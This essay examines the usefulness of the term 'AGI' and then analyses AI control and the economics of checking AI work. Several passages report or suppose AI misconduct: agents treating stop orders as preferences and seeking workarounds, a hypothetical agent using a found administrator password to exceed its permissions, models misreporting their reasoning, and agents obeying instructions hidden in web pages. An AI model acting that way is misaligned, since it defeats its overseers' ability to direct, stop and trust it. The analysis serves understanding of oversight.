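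The traps are real, but several of these cases have little to do with AGI. The image-recognition failure and the luck of deep learning would have happened even if nobody had coined the term. To show that AGI talk makes bad science worse, someone could compare papers that claim progress towards AGI with similar papers that claim progress on a named task, and count how often each group overstates its results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't make this comparison. Their case is strongest for Generality Debt, because the promise of generality itself lets people postpone the decision.

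"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" makes three recommendations. Researchers should state specific goals. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, and spread its computing power among them. Users, other disciplines, data annotators and people affected by the results should help choose the goals. The paper also considers keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, and concedes that it can't rule this out. But it argues that people who want AGI as a goal usually want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries associations no definition will remove. If the field does need a single goal, the paper suggests benefiting human beings. This is at least as vague as AGI, though the paper points out that researchers have established ways to test whether a technology meets people's needs.

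A natural reply is that a loose shared aim has attracted talent and money, some of which has produced real progress. Goertzel wanted the term partly to attract them, when AGI was still the kind of unfashionable goal that a more pluralist field would have made room for. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2023. AlphaFold came from DeepMind, whose founders were aiming at AGI.

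AlphaFold's developers had a much narrower target, though. They tried to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so they could measure their errors exactly. The goal of AGI may have helped DeepMind hire them, but they couldn't have used it to test whether their program worked. The reply is therefore a fair defence of AGI as an ambition but a weak defence of it as a measure of progress. We can't know how much of the money depended on the word, because we can't observe what would have been raised in the 2010s with a different one.

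### Whether the term shields companies

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that companies' repeated claims that AGI is close are central to how they raise investment. It says these claims also make the industry's present course look inevitable and give governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who argued that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so it is better to build data centres and let future AI solve the problem.

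In their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that both hopes and fears about all-powerful machines distract people from the harm automated systems are doing now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, as calling AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes".

These critics have good evidence that companies make bold predictions and that many researchers have doubted them. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey doesn't show that the companies were wrong, because models have improved greatly since then and the respondents may not have agreed on what AGI was.

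The claim that the word changed what governments and investors did is an inference. Good evidence would be that an official dropped a planned rule because AGI was coming, or that investors would have paid less for the same products under a plainer name. AI Now points out that the Biden and Trump administrations both helped American companies in the race to AGI, but governments also help makers of steel, aircraft and computer chips without any promise of AGI.

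AI Now's own account of the 1980s suggests that a government can overspend on grand promises about AI without using the term AGI. Before the term existed, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to bring general advances in AI. Hopes of new weapons and fear of Japanese competition helped win support for the program, which AI Now describes as a failure.

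The charge is more convincing when it rests on the term's vagueness. Other people can check a company's claim that its model outperforms doctors at reading X-rays, but nobody can disprove Brockman's claim that the AGI era has begun, because he gave no test for it. A company that makes such a claim can get the publicity of a great achievement without risking being proved wrong.

### As a contract term

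Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing power. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter.

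That wording is precise enough for a mission statement but not for a contract. Suppose that OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year until AGI arrived, and the companies disagreed by two years about when that was. The dispute would be over $20 billion, and the answer might depend on whether "most" work means most hours or most wages.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature announcement based on some high-performing model. OODA Loop, summarising a press report, says that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that such a benchmark was reachable. Each side's belief matched its interests, and though both may have been sincere, neither could use the definition to prove it.

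The companies also added a financial test. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the charter's wording, and notes that OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Bloomberg reports that Microsoft's internal plans from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its investment, which gives some idea of why the profit figure mattered.

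This test still required judgement, although profits are easier to measure than intelligence. As reported, it concerned systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so somebody would have had to forecast what a new model could earn. The companies would have had the same reasons to disagree about that forecast as about AGI.

Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in October of that year. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The agreement also reduced what depended on the verdict:

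| Arrangement | How the companies would establish AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI alone applied the charter's wording | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Much the same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declared it and a panel verified it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue, and access to research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
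| April 2026 | No procedure announced | Apparently nothing |

Under the October terms, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* points out that the companies didn't say who would serve on it or how they would choose the members. This omission was serious because experts can reach opposite verdicts on much the same evidence, as Chen's team and its critics did in *Nature*. The choice of members could have determined whether Microsoft's revenue share ended or continued for years.

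One provision of the October agreement relied on computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence and so easier for the companies to agree on. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI itself before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. Both changed on 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

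The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the expert panel has also been abolished and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports this reading.

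The companies may have dropped the clause for reasons other than doubts about the definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. Still, the terms that replaced the clause show that such a term must let people with opposite interests reach the same answer from evidence they can both see. If they can't, they need somebody neutral with a known standard. The replacements, a date and a spending cap, meet this requirement almost perfectly, although they don't measure what the technology can do.

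Musk's lawsuit could have put the same problem before a court. *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown with Sam Altman* (Observer, 2026) reports that he wanted, among other things, a legal determination of whether OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI. The jury rejected the suit in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). But the request also counts somewhat against the view that the term only protects companies, because OpenAI's promise of AGI for the benefit of humanity gave a rival something to hold it to.

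### As a policy threshold

Suppose a government passed a law under which companies took on new duties once they had built AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such a law would be waiting for a moment that never comes, because AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project. Anyone watching the test could see that the bomb worked, and it quickly changed the war and world politics. They expect AGI to be different, for these reasons:

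1. AI systems have no capability threshold with special significance, and a system can satisfy some definitions of AGI while failing badly at many real tasks.
2. New technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. They need useful products, trained workers, reorganised firms and suitable laws, and with electricity and computers all this took decades.
3. A system's capability is different from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do.
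4. An announcement of AGI therefore gives businesses and governments no reason to act, and people will be able to judge only in hindsight whether a particular system transformed anything.

They wrote this in 2025, after some commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI. The conflicting verdicts on Astra a year later fit their first point. On adoption, they note that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was revolutionary because it lasted so long. At 3% a year, an economy grows more than fourfold in fifty years.

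The point about adoption is convincing for jobs and economic growth, but less so for harm. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around a new AI system, but a criminal who wants to break into its network needs only access to a capable one. Slow adoption alone gives little protection against someone who uses a dangerous capability in its first week, though Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of advanced systems by limiting their power.

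The main reason for wanting a threshold is that it lets governments prepare strict duties in advance and apply them only to the systems that seem to need them. Governments need time to write laws, hire inspectors and set up testing laboratories. If they wait until the harm is obvious, these measures will come too late for the first victims, but imposing the strictest duties on all software now would burden thousands of harmless products.

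A legal threshold doesn't have to mark a sudden change. Many countries set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.05%. A driver doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that level, but the police can measure it, and more alcohol means more danger. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

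Governments could still need a threshold even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI won't arrive at a distinct moment. AGI makes a bad threshold because there is no agreed way to measure it. A regulator would face the same dispute as Microsoft and OpenAI, but with many more companies and no option of replacing the question with a payment date.

Computation can be measured, but it is an imperfect measure of capability because it is an input. Suppose developers halved the computation needed for the same results every year. After three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations would be as capable as one that had needed 10²⁵, but would fall well below the EU's threshold. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or test directly for the abilities that cause concern.

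### What the substitutes let people check

Several writers have proposed other terms. "Transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky popularised at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, works much faster than a person, and can run as millions of copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. Toner suggests naming specific milestones instead.

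| Term | What someone could check | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Growth, employment and other effects | Anything before the effects appear |
| Powerful AI | Speed, number of copies, and length of unsupervised work | Whether it is "smarter" than a Nobel Prize winner |
| Superintelligence | Whether people still do better in some important domain | Whether it is superior in virtually all the others |
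| Specific capabilities | Each ability on the list | Whether the list includes the abilities that matter |

"Transformative AI" avoids arguments about minds, since economists can measure its effects without deciding whether anything is intelligent. But they can measure those effects only after they occur, so the term is almost useless as an early warning. A claim of "superintelligence" is easier to refute than to confirm, because one good counterexample in an important domain is enough. LeCun offered one about driving in his reply to Musk. Goldfeder and colleagues' "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" at least refers to something measurable, learning speed, although someone must first choose the tasks.

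Lists of capabilities are the best of these for a contract or a law, provided that the tests exist beforehand. OpenAI, for example, has set a goal that outsiders can't check until it publishes a test. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and a few months later he and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder quotes them as saying that they will "define what that means" when the time comes.

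A list can also miss danger that comes from a combination of abilities. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence together, and he thinks people would lose control of systems with high levels of all three. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but it does one job and does not act on its own. A robot vacuum cleaner acts on its own but can only clean floors. A rule aimed at the combination would cover neither, and the developer of a system it did cover could give up one of the properties and keep the other two.

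Autonomy is the hardest of the three to assess because, like Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, it depends heavily on the software around a model. A customer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by giving it tools and letting it run repeatedly without waiting for a person. An inspector who examined only the model as sold might record little autonomy, even if buyers could make it autonomous in an afternoon. To apply Aguirre's definition, inspectors would also have to test what customers could build with the model.

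## What control means, and what would make it scarce

The software around a model affects both how autonomous it is and how well people can control it. One company may run a model inside a program that records every action and asks permission before spending money, while another runs the same model with neither safeguard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, and warns that putting a person in the chain of decisions isn't enough to establish control.

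"Control is scarcer than intelligence" summarizes several arguments about such arrangements. Someone can make one of these arguments without accepting the others or the summary.

### Four parts of control

Control has four parts, and people can have some without the others:

1. directing a system, which includes setting limits on what it may do
2. finding out what it did
3. stopping it or correcting the results
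4. having these powers in the right hands

Suppose a shopkeeper buys an agent that orders stock overnight. Every morning she gets a complete and accurate list of what it ordered, but the orders are final, and only the agent's supplier can change its instructions or switch it off. She pays the bills and knows everything the agent did, but the supplier controls it.

Directing an agent involves permissions as well as instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing agents, drawn up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One is "least privilege", or giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. A spending limit, for example, works without anybody watching, so control doesn't require a person to approve every action.

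Finding out what an agent did is easier than finding out why, because a log can list every command without recording the reasons for them. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but what they write isn't always an accurate account of how they reached the answer. Casper and Mindermann describe models that gave a logical argument as the source of their answer when they had used a hint, such as every correct answer in the test being "B".

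People can unplug a machine they don't understand, so the claim in a Gresham College lecture (2026) that "If we cannot read a system, we cannot control or govern it" is too strong. But people who can't tell what a machine is doing may not realise that they should unplug it, or know what to repair afterwards.

To stop a system in time, people need enough information to notice the problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on without it. A hospital would be in this position if it let an agent schedule all its operations and then dismissed its schedulers. Stopping a system also doesn't correct what it has already done. If an agent has sent 10,000 wrong bills, switching it off prevents more from going out, but the ones already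 sent still have to be recalled.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, distinguishes two ways of losing control. Either the thing no longer runs as people want, or people can no longer manage it. If the shopkeeper could no longer manage her agent, she would have lost control in the second way, even if it ordered exactly the right stock for years.

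It also matters who holds the powers. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the person who oversees a system need not be the person who uses it. A bank clerk might use an AI system to process loans while a colleague watches for discriminatory decisions, and the customer has no control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that many risks would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, partly because a handful of companies could absorb much of social and economic life. Those companies might then have plenty of control over their systems while nearly everybody else had none.

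### Alignment, reliability and security

Casper and Mindermann explain that in engineering, "control" usually means managing a running system so that it does what people want despite disturbances, often through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off. Casper and Mindermann treat control as a separate task from specifying, building and verifying a system.

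Reliability and security, like alignment, can come apart from control:

| Property | What it means | How it can fail without the others failing |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system's aims match what its developers or users intend | A sales agent misleads customers to meet its target, but its manager notices and stops it |
| Reliability | The system does its task correctly time after time | A translation program makes frequent mistakes, which an editor catches |
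| Security | Outsiders can't interfere with the system or steal it | A thief copies a company's model, which keeps working normally for the company |
| Control | The right people can direct the system, find out what it did, and stop or correct it | An agent does excellent work that nobody could have inspected or interrupted |

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define controllability as a system's ability to remain "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" while people are using it. They add that the system must still be useful when nobody intervenes. Without this condition, a system that never did anything would count as perfectly controllable.

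One paper argues that a system can behave well on average and still fail to obey an order to stop. The agents in its tests often treated such orders as mere preferences, acknowledging a restriction and then looking for another way to the same result. The tests used tasks designed to be risky, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

A forum post, *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”*, instead reserves "control" for measures, such as monitoring, that don't directly change how an agent makes decisions but limit the damage and let people recover from it. By this definition, training an agent to obey a stop command is part of alignment, while a switch that cuts its power is part of control. The distinction is useful to engineers because the switch may still work if the training fails. But if control is an ability people have, either method can provide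 it.

Security is mostly about who controls an agent. An agent that obeys instructions an attacker hid in a web page is still easy to direct, but the wrong person is directing it.

### Two cases on the boundary

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its payroll records to a new system by Friday. The agent's account can't open one of the databases, so the agent searches the company's files, finds an administrator's password and uses it. The records arrive on time and without errors.

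The agent was capable and did the task reliably, but the company failed to direct it, because its limit on what the agent could open didn't hold. If nobody noticed, the company also failed to find out what the agent did. If monitoring software had blocked the password at once, the company would have kept control, even though the agent had tried to exceed its authority. Either way, there was an alignment problem, assuming the company really wanted the agent to stay within its permissions. Leaving a password in a file was also poor security, but deleting it would block only one way around the limit.

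Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete "the old customer files". She means files from before 2020, but the agent deletes the files of former customers, including some from last month. The agent had permission to delete files and was trying to do what she wanted, but it misunderstood an instruction that many people would also have misunderstood.

Whether she has lost control depends on what she can do next. If the agent lists the files it deleted and the company has a backup, she can restore them quickly, and the deletion is an ordinary mistake in a system under control. If she discovers the loss months later and there is no backup, control has failed, even if the agent meant well.

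So the payroll agent can produce a perfect result while control fails, and the filing agent can make a bad mistake while its manager keeps control. If every mistake counted as a failure of control, "control is scarce" would mean little more than "AI systems still make mistakes". The remedies also differ, because a better model would probably have asked the manager which files she meant, but in the payroll job it might only have found the password sooner.

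### Whether control is itself a capability

The case of the customer files suggests an objection to comparing control with intelligence at all. Following instructions is a skill, and better models tend to have more of it. They can notice ambiguity, remember limits set hours earlier, and explain what they did. If control is just one of a model's capabilities, asking whether it is scarcer than intelligence compares a part with the whole.

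*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers a related objection, that training models on people's preferences will eventually align them so well that nobody needs to oversee them. It replies, in part, that current regulations and safety frameworks require oversight, but this doesn't show that oversight will always be necessary. It also argues that a perfect agent is unrealistic, partly because different users want conflicting things.

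Its best reply is about training, which depends on people's ratings. If tired or overly trusting raters approve bad work, the training rewards whatever made them approve it. The ratings then no longer reliably show that the model is doing what people want, and more training on them won't help. The paper recommends checking the ratings against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system.

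A more general answer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. By intelligence he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

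1. Skill at finding means is useful for any end, whether that is curing a disease, calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island.
2. Getting better at finding means therefore doesn't by itself give an agent a different end.
3. Someone might reply that a very intelligent agent would discover what is truly good and so come to want it. But David Hume held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. Even if Hume was wrong, the agent might have stronger desires that overrode the discovery, or might plan brilliantly without ever making it.

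Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

If he is right, an agent could understand an instruction perfectly and be able to follow it, yet have no aim of doing so. Greater capability would therefore not guarantee greater control.

But the thesis is about which agents are possible, while the objection is about the models companies build. Age and wealth can vary independently, yet older people tend to be richer. Similarly, training could make models both more capable and more obedient. Bostrom himself says that if designers succeed in giving an agent the goal they chose, greater intelligence will make it more resourceful in pursuing that goal. The thesis is also about goals, so it bears more directly on alignment than on control. People might control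 an agent with very strange goals by giving it few permissions.

If the objection were entirely right, a firm that bought a more capable model would also get better control, so there would be no need to count control as a separate resource. The firm would have to pay for control separately if capability and obedience were unrelated in practice, and some argue that greater capability would make control harder to get.

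Better models seem to help with some parts of control more than others. They help most with directing, because they misunderstand less. They can also help people find out what happened, for example by reading logs that nobody has time to read. But then people need to know whether they can trust the model that reads the logs, and Casper and Mindermann say that nobody has verified that these AI overseers are aligned. Stopping and correcting depend heavily on switches, permissions and backups outside the model. Who holds these powers depends on law, contracts and ownership, which a better model doesn't change.

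Control and intelligence are therefore worth counting separately, even though one can sometimes supply the other, just as time and money are separate resources even though people often spend money to save time. The exchange can also work in the other direction. Casper and Mindermann warn that methods for overseeing highly capable systems could help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

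### Three senses of "scarcer"

"Scarcer" could mean that there is less control than people need, that control is the binding constraint, or that control is growing more slowly than intelligence. All three can be true at once, but none guarantees the others.

Control and intelligence have no common unit, so nobody can compare them directly, but each can be compared with how much of it is needed. If a firm has 90% of the drafting ability it needs and 20% of the checking ability, checking is scarcer in the sense that it falls further short. This comparison requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and people may disagree about that.

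An input is the binding constraint when more of it would improve the result and more of the other inputs would not. Casper and Mindermann find different constraints in different fields. In protecting children from AI-generated abuse images, they say, the science is fairly mature, and the binding constraint is getting companies to agree on standards, adopt them, and build safeguards that people can't easily remove. For agents in business, they describe worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to adoption. This only partly supports the claim that control is what holds agents back, because reliability isn't the same as control.

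Some people worry that control is growing more slowly than AI capabilities. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, says the gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" remains "a critical challenge". Casper and Mindermann likewise say capabilities are rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks.

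Slower growth doesn't always mean a shortage. Suppose that in one year a firm's agents go from 10 drafts a day to 20, while its reviewers go from 100 checks a day to 110. Drafting has grown by 100% and checking by only 10%, but the firm still has 90 checks a day to spare. If both kept growing at these rates, drafts would overtake checks in the fourth year, at 160 a day against about 146. Slower growth can lead to a shortage later, and how soon depends on the starting point.

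### An illustration with one reviewer

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that agents draft 100 pieces of work a day and that one reviewer can check 20. The firm uses nothing that she hasn't approved, and for now all the drafts are good. The number approved each day is then whichever is smaller, the number of drafts or the number of checks:

$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{drafts}, \text{checks})$$

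| Drafts a day | Reviewers | Possible checks | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

At 100 drafts a day, doubling the agents adds nothing, while a second reviewer doubles what the firm can use. At 10 drafts a day, doubling the agents doubles the output, and a second reviewer would have nothing to do. A single reviewer becomes the limit above 20 drafts a day, which a firm could reach as its agents improved. Catalini, Hui and Wu have built an economic model on a similar comparison between the cost of doing work and the cost of checking it.

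The example supports the claim about control less strongly if some of the drafts are bad. Suppose the agents still write 100 drafts but only half are good enough, so the reviewer checks 20 and approves 10. A second reviewer would raise the number approved to 20, but so would agents whose drafts were all good. Intelligence can therefore still be worth paying for when there are too few reviewers, if it improves the work rather than just producing more of it.

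How scarce the reviewer is also depends on how much checking the task needs. If the drafts are verses for birthday cards, the firm might check one in ten and accept a few bad rhymes, so her 20 checks would cover 200 drafts a day. If they are instructions for giving medicine to patients, the firm might check each one twice, so her 20 checks would cover only 10. At 100 drafts a day, the card company could double its output without hiring another reviewer, while the medical firm would need nine more to keep up.

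The shortage can also move to another stage of the work. If the medical firm hired those nine reviewers but its hospitals could train staff to use only five new instructions a day, 95 of the 100 approved instructions would have to wait. A more intelligent agent or an eleventh reviewer would not help more of them reach patients.

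## The argument from the cost of checking AI work

At the firm with one reviewer, extra drafts were useless because nobody had time to check them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the whole economy is moving toward the same problem. They write that as agents become cheaper, the binding constraint on growth shifts from intelligence to "human verification bandwidth", meaning people's capacity to judge results, find out what agents did, and take responsibility for it.

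They therefore say the debate about whether a system counts as AGI is "rapidly becoming a distraction", because human and machine minds are specialised for such different things that the exact point of parity has no economic importance. This does not imply that the name is wrong, and they use "AGI" throughout the paper.

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Computing power and recorded knowledge keep making it cheaper for agents to do work.
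2. Checking the work takes human time and experience, which grow slowly.
3. The amount of work agents can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check.
4. Firms release unchecked work anyway, because they get the benefit and other people bear much of the damage.
5. Automation also removes the jobs in which people learn to check.

The paper is theoretical. It cites other people's evidence but doesn't fit its own equations to data.

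### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In the model, the cost of having an agent do a task is

$$c_A = \frac{\text{complexity of the task}}{\text{computing power} \times \text{knowledge}}$$

Knowledge includes both what is public and what a firm has recorded privately. If either computing power or knowledge doubles, the cost halves. The cost of checking the result is

$$c_H = \text{wage} \times \frac{\text{time until a mistake shows}}{\text{experience}}$$

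A programmer learns about some mistakes within milliseconds, when the code fails to run, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often tell that something will go wrong long before it does.

Suppose a mistake takes two months to show. A trainee with a wage of 20 and 1 unit of experience can check the work for 40, while an expert with a wage of 60 and 6 units of experience can check it for 20. If demand for experts raises their wage to 150, the expert's check costs 50, even though the expert is just as quick. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease".

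The formula treats checkers as on duty until the result is known, because they remain responsible for it. This probably overstates the cost of checking work whose results take a long time to appear. A doctor can be responsible for thousands of prescriptions at once, and insurers can spread the risk of the few that go wrong. But pension advice is plainly harder to check than arithmetic.

A firm gives a task to an agent when that costs less than a person's wage, and pays for a check when the check fits its budget. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks. Agents cost less than people for seven of them, checks fit the budget for five, and four tasks meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the seven and the five the "measurability gap", which here is two tasks out of ten, or 0.2. The "verifiable share" is the four tasks that meet both conditions, or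 0.4.

The gap of two tasks can be misleading, because agents would do three tasks that nobody could afford to check. The remaining checkable task is one that agents can't do cheaply, so being able to check it doesn't help. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the risk comes from the three tasks. They use "verifiable share" sometimes for the share of all tasks (4 out of 10) and sometimes for the share of the tasks that agents do (4 out of 7).

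The two costs divide all work into four zones. The everyday examples here are not from the paper.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for an agent** | Safe Industrial Zone: converting a recipe from cups to grams | Runaway Risk Zone: planning somebody's savings for the next 30 years |
| **Expensive for an agent** | Human Artisan Zone: cutting hair, which the customer can judge in a mirror | Pure Tacit Zone: settling a family quarrel, where nobody may know for years whether it helped |

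Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products to succeed. A user can see within seconds whether a picture is good. The researchers expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow as agents take on longer jobs, because cheaper computing moves tasks into the top row without making them easier to check.

### Why checkers could become scarcer

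Catalini and colleagues expect the capacity to check AI work to grow slowly, and they think the number of people able to check it could even fall, partly because of what they call the "missing junior loop". Junior lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting ordinary ones, so if agents do the drafting, firms lose the work that trains their future experts.

In the simplest version of the model, a profession's experience grows through routine work and deliberate practice, and fades at a constant rate. Suppose a profession has 100 units of experience and loses 10% of it a year, while routine work adds 10 units a year, so the stock is stable. If agents take over 70% of the routine work, the rest adds only 3 units a year. The stock then falls towards 30, but is still about 72 after five years. The decline is slow enough for firms to overlook until they need more experts than they have.

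They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is evidence that firms are employing fewer juniors, which is how the loss of expertise would start, but not yet that there are fewer competent checkers. A study of robotic surgery comes closer to showing a loss of expertise, because it found that trainee surgeons had fewer chances to operate and had to pick up essential skills through unofficial practice.

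The model questionably assumes that people gain experience by doing routine work or practising, but not by checking. A lawyer who spent five years correcting agents' contracts would surely learn something about contracts. If so, the stock of experience would fall less than the model predicts. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that AI simulations could replace some of the lost training, as flight simulators do for pilots. But they see a limit to this, because a machine can also learn any task that can be simulated perfectly.

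The other cause of decline is the "codifier's curse". When a senior lawyer corrects an agent's contract, the firm can record the correction and use it to train the next agent. The lawyer is paid for helping to make their own expertise less valuable later. Refusing wouldn't help much, because another lawyer with similar knowledge would probably accept the money.

This is a good reason for experts to worry about their wages, but it doesn't clearly make checking scarcer. Corrections that teach an agent to write better contracts could also teach a program to find bad ones. Catalini and colleagues say that well-audited records can make checking cheaper. The model doesn't settle the empirical question of whether experts' corrections mainly help machines do the work or help people check it.

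### Why a firm might skip a worthwhile check

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to release AI work they can't check, because a firm often pays for only part of the damage its mistakes cause. A shortage of checking would then do more harm than if firms held that work back. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad work looks like good work when it arrives.

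The numbers in this illustration are invented. Each correct piece of work is worth 100 to the firm that produces it, but 2% of pieces are wrong and worth nothing. Each wrong piece the firm releases does 3,000 of damage, so the damage averages 60 per piece if the firm checks nothing. Checking a piece costs 30 and catches every error. The firm bears a third of any damage, and its customers and others bear the rest.

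| Average value per piece | To society | To the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Release without checking | 98 − 60 = 38 | 98 − 20 = 78 |
| Check, then release | 98 − 30 = 68 | 98 − 30 = 68 |

Society gains 30 per piece if the firm checks, but the firm gains 10 by not checking. The firm can make this choice without being careless or mistaken about the risk. It would check if it had to bear more than half the damage, or if the price of a check fell below 20. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend stricter liability, compulsory insurance and better tools for checking.

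A more accurate agent can leave society worse off. If 4% of the agent's work were wrong, the firm's share of the damage would average 40 per piece, so the firm would pay 30 to check each one, and each piece would be worth 66 to society. If the error rate fell to 2%, the firm's share would average 20, less than the cost of a check, so the firm would stop checking and the value to society would fall to 38. Society would not be as well off as it was with the worse agent until the error rate fell to about 1.1%. Below 1%, checking would cost society more than the damage it prevented.

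The illustration therefore supports the claim that control can be the binding constraint, but only for a certain range of error rates. If an agent almost never made mistakes, most checking would be unnecessary, and a good enough agent would have been the scarce thing. The more damage each error does, the lower the error rate has to be before checking stops being worth its cost. If each error did 300,000 of damage, that point would come at an error rate of 0.01%.

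### A company that doubled its output

Software is a good place to look for evidence, because developers have long checked one another's work and kept records of it. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before merging it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, they can revert (undo) it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The officer chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed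 the same.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

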